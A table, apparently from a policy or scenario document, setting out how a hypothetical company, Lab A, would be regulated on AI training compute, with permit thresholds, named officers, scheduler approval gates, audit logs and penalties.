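| Trigger | Count all training compute for each model. Above 10^25 FLOP the model needs a permit, and it may not pass the yearly ceiling. | Whitlock's engineers count, and Rocha checks | A correction for a reported mistake, and a fine for a repeated one |
| Legal duty | Do no training above the threshold without permission, in any country or through any supplier | Lab A as a company | A fine of up to 12 percent of revenue |
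| Named people | Whitlock owns the controls, Peter Amsel stands in for her, and Rocha reports to the board committee | The three of them, with the chief executive | Personal penalties, and no new large runs if a post stays empty for more than 14 days |
| Approval gate | The scheduler starts no job that needs a permit and lacks one | The authority decides within 45 days | The run stops, and Lab A erases the model |
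| Audit record | Keep a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and account for every chip-hour each quarter | Rocha and two resident inspectors | An investigation if Lab A cannot explain a gap above 1 percent within ten days |
| Penalty | Match the response to the gain, the intent and whether Lab A reported the breach | The authority and the courts | If the government fails to act, other parties can complain or suspend their own limits |
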